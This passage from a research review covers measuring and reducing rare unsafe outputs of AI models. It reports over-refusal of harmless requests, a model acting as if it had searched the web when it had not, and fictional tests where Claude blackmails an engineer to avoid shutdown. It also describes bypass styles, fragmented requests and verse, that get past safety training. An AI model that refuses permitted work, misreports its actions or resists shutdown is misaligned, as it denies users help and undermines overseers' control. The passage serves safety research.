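1. It tests 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe answers. The lowest score among these becomes the first threshold.
2. It makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, accepting only changes that keep the severity above the threshold, until it again has 1,000 prompts.
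3. It repeats the process with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target severity.

Each completed stage represents a tenth of the one before, so with m sets of prompts the estimate is

estimated failure rate = 0.1^(m−1) × share of the last set that reaches the target

Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers would reach 20,000 tokens. They used three intermediate thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. A tenth of each of the first three sets of answers passed its threshold, and 33.5 percent of the fourth set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

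In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95 percent interval. Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events. They also tested only over-long and repetitive answers, which suit the method because length and repetition increase gradually. Harmfulness may instead jump from flat refusals to a fully unsafe answer, in which case the early stages would have no partly harmful answers to build on.

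The choice of surrogate changed some estimates by nearly two orders of magnitude. Qwen3.8-27B gave extremely repetitive answers to 5 percent of prompts built with one surrogate and 0.09 percent of those built with another. The two figures describe different distributions of prompts, so neither is wrong. Eshra and colleagues present the estimates as a common measure for comparing models, not as rates that users would experience. Prompts assembled from the nearest tokens are also unlikely to resemble requests that people write.

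### Forecasting from a small test

A developer may test 1,000 prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate what the larger number will bring, provided that both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. They measure p(x) for each test prompt, which gives information even when no answer is unsafe, and look at how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, they find that roughly

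−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They fit C and k to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the riskiest prompt in a set of 100 has about a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in a set of 1,000 has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. The formula predicts that it will halve again with each tenfold increase in the size of the set, giving 1 in 100 for a set of 10,000 and 1 in 10 for a set of 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures.

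Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which missed answers that gave the same information in different wording. Forecasts were also accurate in a smaller test that counted any answer containing a telltale keyword. The importance-sampling estimates of Angell and colleagues could replace the fixed sentence.

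The forecast accounts only for scale. For each substance, a model wrote all 100,000 prompts from a single instruction, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users send other kinds of prompts. A curve fitted to plain questions cannot predict failures from a separate group of much riskier prompts written in verse.

### Using real conversations

Past conversations offer a more realistic distribution. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write a new one. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared these rates with those after release.

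Over three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This happened mainly because the simulated software differed from the real product, rather than because users asked for different things. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for that model would have been about 2.5-fold. Overall, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better mainly where a rate had changed substantially.

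Real conversations include unusual requests that no tester would think of, but only as often as users make them. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million; the chance that it does is about 10 percent. They suggest over-sampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. That would not help with failures that depend on something only the new model can do, because users had no reason to ask the old model for it.

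### Requests with no weight

Every estimate over prompts uses some distribution D(x), whether it comes from a surrogate model, a written instruction or last month's users. If D(x) is zero for a kind of request, failures on those requests add nothing to the estimate, however frequent they are. Importance sampling cannot correct this, because the weight of such a request is also zero.

Suppose a tester's prompts never include verse, and the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of them. In real use, one harmful request in 1,000 is in verse, and the model fails on 40 percent of those. The true failure rate is 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.4, or about 5 in 10,000. More tests without verse would make the tester more certain of an estimate that is about a fifth of the true rate.

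A tester can limit the damage without knowing what is missing. If the missing kinds make up at most a share δ of real requests, and the model fails on every one of them, the true rate is at most

(1 − δ) × measured rate + δ

The formula for zero failures can give an upper bound on δ. If a tester reads 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests from real users and finds none whose kind is missing from the test distribution, the 95 percent upper bound on δ is 0.1 percent. In the example, where the measured rate is 0.01 percent, the true rate would be at most about 0.11 percent. This bound is loose, and it holds only if the tester can recognise unfamiliar kinds of harmful request and future users resemble past ones.

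## Can wider training coverage close the gap, and what does it cost?

Wider training coverage narrows the gap, but no experiment has shown that it closes the gap. Interventions calibrated on more varied examples suppress more forms of a concept, and some methods do this with little damage to harmless outputs. But most tests used forms similar to those in the training data, so they are weak evidence about kinds of instance that the developer never thought of.

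Suppose a harmful concept has 100 rare kinds of instance, all equally common, and a model gives unsafe answers to 60 percent of the requests of each kind. A developer adds examples of 20 kinds to the training data and eliminates failures on those. If the training has no effect on the other 80 kinds, the average failure rate across all 100 falls to 48 percent, but an adversary who picks one of the 80 still succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the training also halves failures on those 80, the adversary's success rate falls to 30 percent. Finding out which has happened requires testing the model on kinds left out of the training.

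### Several prototypes for one concept

A violent picture may show blood, a gunfight or a riot. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give examples in which two recent erasure methods removed bloodshed but still let the model draw gunfights and riots. They argue that a broad concept has several forms, which a single direction cannot represent. Their method finds a separate direction for each form:

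1. For each harmful concept, the developer generates 400 prompts that include it and a matching version of each prompt without it. For example, one prompt might describe a street with a riot, and its match the same street with a calm crowd.
2. The image model draws four pictures from each prompt and four from its match, using the same random starting points for both.
3. An image encoder turns the pictures into embeddings. Within each pair of prompts, the program subtracts every embedding without the concept from every embedding with it. This gives 16 differences per pair, or 6,400 in all.
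4. A clustering algorithm sorts the differences into 16 groups. The average of each group is a prototype.
5. The image model takes text as input, so for each prototype the program searches for an artificial prompt whose embedding points in a similar direction.
6. When a user enters a prompt, the program finds the artificial prompt most similar to it. If the similarity is above a threshold, the program steers the picture away from that artificial prompt.

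The last step subtracts one more term from the usual formula for following a prompt:

β[ε(x_t, p, t) − ε(x_t, t)]

Here p is the chosen artificial prompt and β is the strength of the correction. With only one cluster, the prototype would be the ordinary difference in means.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the 4,703 Inappropriate Image Prompts. A detector flagged 35.6 percent of the unedited model's images, 5.2 percent of those made with prototypes, and 5.7 percent of those made with TRCE, the best competing method. If each prompt produced one image, the two methods differ by about 24 images, which could easily be due to chance. TRCE did better on two of the seven categories, illegal activity and shocking content.

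The results for violence are hard to reconcile with the examples of gunfights and riots. The detector flagged 5.8 percent of images in this category with prototypes, 6.2 percent with TRCE and 6.3 percent with the much older ESD. If TRCE regularly failed to remove such scenes, it should have done much worse. Perhaps few of the prompts led to gunfights or riots, or the detector mainly recognises blood. Separate results for each form of violence would settle this.

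An experiment that varied the number of prototypes from 1 to 128 provides better evidence for using several. For both sexual and shocking content, erasure became more effective as the number rose to 16. The images matched their prompts less well at 16, but the match improved again with larger numbers.

Some prototypes captured harmless things. The words closest to the violence prototypes included "bartender", "stadiums" and "cheerleader", and five of the 16 prototypes for illegal activity were mainly about graffiti and street art. A user who asks for a mural may therefore get a picture without the painted artwork.

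The similarity threshold spares many harmless prompts from correction, but it also leaves harmful prompts uncorrected if they are far from every prototype. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these harmful prompts, but it would also affect more harmless ones.

The test prompts came from users rather than the developer's templates, so the test covered unfamiliar wording. But Cai and colleagues did not leave a whole form of a concept out of the calibration. They could, for instance, remove every riot prompt from the 400 violence prompts and check whether the prototypes for other kinds of violence still suppressed riots.

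### Changing the target but not its surroundings

Developers can also widen coverage by putting the concept's name in many different sentences. For example, they might train a model to respond to "a garbage truck on a snowy street" as it would to a neutral prompt. But this also trains the model to leave out the snow and the street, because the loss doesn't distinguish them from the truck.

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, avoid this by putting the same context on both sides of the loss. Their method, Diversified Unlearning, minimises the average of

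‖ε_θ(x_t, context + target, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, context + anchor, t)‖²

For example, the edited model might learn to treat "Henry Cavill waving" the way the original model treats "a man waving". Both prompts include waving, so the model has to change only the actor. A language model writes the contexts, and most experiments used 20 prompts per concept.

In one test, Pham and colleagues erased five objects at once, including churches and parachutes. They used an image classifier to check whether those objects had disappeared and whether the model could still generate others, such as golf balls. They compared ordinary training, plain augmentation (more contexts for the target only) and the paired version. AP is designed to protect the concepts most at risk from an erasure, and AdvUnlearn trains the model against adversarial prompts.

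| Method | Target not the classifier's first guess | Target not in its first five guesses | Other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 89.1% | 75.4% | 47.0% |
| ESD, plain augmentation | 98.7% | 95.8% | 35.0% |
| ESD, paired | 95.4% | 82.1% | 73.0% |
| AP | 92.2% | 82.9% | 60.6% |
| AP, plain augmentation | 98.2% | 95.7% | 45.4% |
| AP, paired | 94.2% | 83.6% | 74.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100.0% | 99.0% | 45.9% |
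| AdvUnlearn, paired | 98.8% | 97.4% | 73.2% |

Plain augmentation made ESD erase more but preserve less. Pairing greatly improved preservation and still erased more than ordinary ESD, but it gave up much of the extra erasure that augmentation had achieved. On the stricter measure in the third column, the target remained among the classifier's first five guesses for 17.9 percent of images after paired training, compared with 4.2 percent after plain augmentation. A developer might accept that loss for churches but not for a dangerous concept. The combination with AdvUnlearn looks more promising because it kept nearly all of the erasure while preserving far more.

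More complex training prompts did not always help. When Pham and colleagues erased the concept of Henry Cavill from a model, moderately complex prompts gave the best balance, and the most complex ones weakened the erasure.

The test prompts for objects included close-up, mid-range and distant views, which were not in the training prompts. But every prompt named the object, so they did not test the descriptions that had bypassed other erasure methods. Pham and colleagues came closer to testing these with the video-game character Mario, whom they described as a stocky plumber in a red hat without giving his name. They report that paired training made the character less likely to appear.

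The results for nudity are stronger evidence that the benefit extends to unfamiliar wording. The training prompts were phrases such as "nudity portrait", while many of the Inappropriate Image Prompts do not mention nudity. Ordinary ESD reduced the number of exposed body parts detected from 743 to 377 (49 percent), and the paired version reduced it to 212 (71 percent).

### Harmless cues in harmful requests

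Language models have also benefited from wider coverage. Unlearning in well-chosen languages carried over better to other languages, JensUn++ remained effective against several unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and training on more varied unsafe answers was followed by fewer failures. But a major drawback for refusal training is over-refusal. For example, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests made it refuse many more harmless ones.

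One reason is that harmful requests contain harmless material. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harm from training requests while keeping as much of the rest as possible. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a question about opening one legally. They call the remaining harmless cues "refusal triggers".

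Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.6 percent of these harmless requests. After training only on the harmful originals, it refused all of them. Adding ordinary instructions with helpful answers lowered the refusal rate to 71 percent. Rewording the harmless requests so that they shared fewer details with the originals lowered it further, to 45 percent.

Xue and colleagues then trained a model on the harmless versions, each paired with a helpful answer. The table compares training on these 248 examples with training the same model on about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

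| Training | Refused difficult harmless requests | Refused school mathematics problems | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 16.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| With ordinary instructions | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| With matched harmless requests | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

A small number of closely matched examples reduced over-refusal far more than a large general collection, but the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.4 to 8.0 percent. Less closely matched examples fell in between, with 3.5 percent unsafe answers but more refusals of ordinary requests. These figures are approximate because Xue and colleagues identified refusals by looking for stock phrases, so a useless answer without such a phrase would count as compliance.

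The experiment suggests that if a developer adds harmful requests in verse to refusal training but no harmless ones, the model may learn to refuse verse. Adding harmless poems should reduce that risk, but the rise in unsafe answers suggests it could also make the model more willing to answer harmful poems. Xue and colleagues tested the models on harmful requests from other collections, but did not leave a style out of the training to see whether the effect carried over to it.

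### Harm that a model has to infer

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested models on a form of request that their safety training probably didn't include. They split harmful requests into two to four fragments and ended each prompt with a neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure. No fragment stated the whole request, so the model had to infer the aim. For comparison, other prompts contained the original request in one piece.

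The table shows results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and for two versions with additional safety training, SafePATH and STAR-1. An answer counts as safe unless it fulfils the harmful request.

| Model | Safe when the harm was stated | Safe when the harm had to be inferred | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100.0% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
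| STAR-1 | 100.0% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Safety training carried over to the fragments, an unfamiliar form, but to very different degrees. SafePATH prevented about 73 percent of the original model's unsafe answers on them, and STAR-1 prevented about 32 percent. A test with only directly stated requests would have made the two safety-trained versions look equally good.

Some of the improvement may come from refusing more often in general, since a model that refuses everything would score 100 percent. This cannot explain all of it, because STAR-1 refused nearly as many harmless requests as SafePATH but was much less safe on fragments.

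The harmless requests came from XSTest, which deliberately uses alarming words, so the models would refuse a smaller share of everyday requests. The number of wrongful refusals could still be large because harmless requests are so common. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests is harmful and that 2 percent of the harmful ones are atypical, which makes 20 atypical harmful requests in every million. If training reduced the failure rate on these from 60 to 10 percent, it would prevent 10 unsafe answers. If 1 percent of the harmless requests resembled those in XSTest, and refusals of them rose from 1.6 to 41.2 percent, the model would wrongly refuse almost 4,000 more requests. That might be worthwhile if the 10 answers would have contained instructions for making a biological weapon, but hardly if they would have contained rude jokes.

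### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI has tried to reduce this trade-off by changing what the training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) starts from the premise that a model trained to refuse can depend too much on how a request sounds. OpenAI's o3 model answered a technically worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance but refused a blunter request for the same information.

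Safe-completion training rewards a model for an answer that is both useful and safe. The reward is

r = h × s

where h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0. Its reward is 0. A general explanation without the dangerous details might have a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety of 1, which gives a reward of 0.5. A flat refusal is also safe but less helpful, so it earns less.

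This should be especially useful when an adversary hides a harmful purpose behind a pretext. The model doesn't have to classify the user as a real student or security expert, as long as it can identify which details would be dangerous whoever has them.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe completion with refusal training in two otherwise similar models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completion produced safer answers when the user's purpose was unclear. When the purpose was openly malicious, its answers were about as safe as those from refusal training, though slightly less safe on requests about illegal activity. On a separate sample, human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and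 the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent.

The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completion, and 14.7 percent of its unsafe answers to prompts related to biological risks had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. GPT-5 was also more capable and had different training data, so safe completion may explain only part of this difference.

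Scoring the answer can leave gaps in coverage, because the reward affects only answers to the training prompts. If none of those prompts are in verse, the model still has to generalise to verse. Yuan and colleagues did not test unusual forms separately. In the poetry experiments, GPT-5 was much safer than most other models, but it gave unsafe answers more often to prompts in verse than to prompts in prose.

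### Teaching reasons

Explaining why a request is harmful might make the intended rule clearer to a model and discourage shortcuts. Anthropic has proposed model spec midtraining for this reason. Developers first train a model on documents that explain the principles behind good behaviour, then on examples of that behaviour.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested a simple version of this idea. They took 256 harmful requests paired with refusals and split each refusal into a stock apology and an explanation of what was wrong with the request. They then trained models on the apology, the explanation or both, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

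Llama-3.1-8B answered 39 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest after training on both parts, 71 percent after training on explanations alone, and 80 percent when the explanations named the specific action requested. Safety changed little. On four sets of harmful requests, including some written to get past safeguards, the model complied with an average of 20 percent after training on explanations alone and 21 percent after training on both parts.

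The stock apology seems to encourage the model to link refusal to single words. In one experiment, Kim and Kim added it only to refusals of requests containing a chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model went from answering 88 percent of harmless questions containing it to answering 72 percent, while the share it answered changed less on average for the other alarming words. Even starting every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" increased over-refusal. The model may connect a single word more easily with a fixed opening than with a varied explanation.

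These results show that explanations can reduce the drawbacks of refusal training, but not that they make it work in more cases. The models were about as safe as before on adversarial wording.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about reach, although it studies a model's own conduct, not its refusal of users' requests. The tests give a Claude model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one fictional scenario, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22 percent of the time.

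The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with a larger set of about 85 million tokens it fell to about 1 percent.

The same improvement came from only 3 million tokens of quite different training data, conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. This data contained no scenarios like those in the tests. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, while training on scenarios like those in the tests did not improve results on measures kept separate from the training.

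The quality of the advice mattered. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of unethical behaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The rewriting probably improved the advice in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

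More varied training also helped, even when the variety had little to do with the tests. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary conversations containing harmful requests, made the background instructions more varied, and added descriptions of software tools the model did not need. Training on a mixture that included these conversations improved the model's behaviour in the dilemmas faster than training on the simpler conversations alone.

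Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the original scenario. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.
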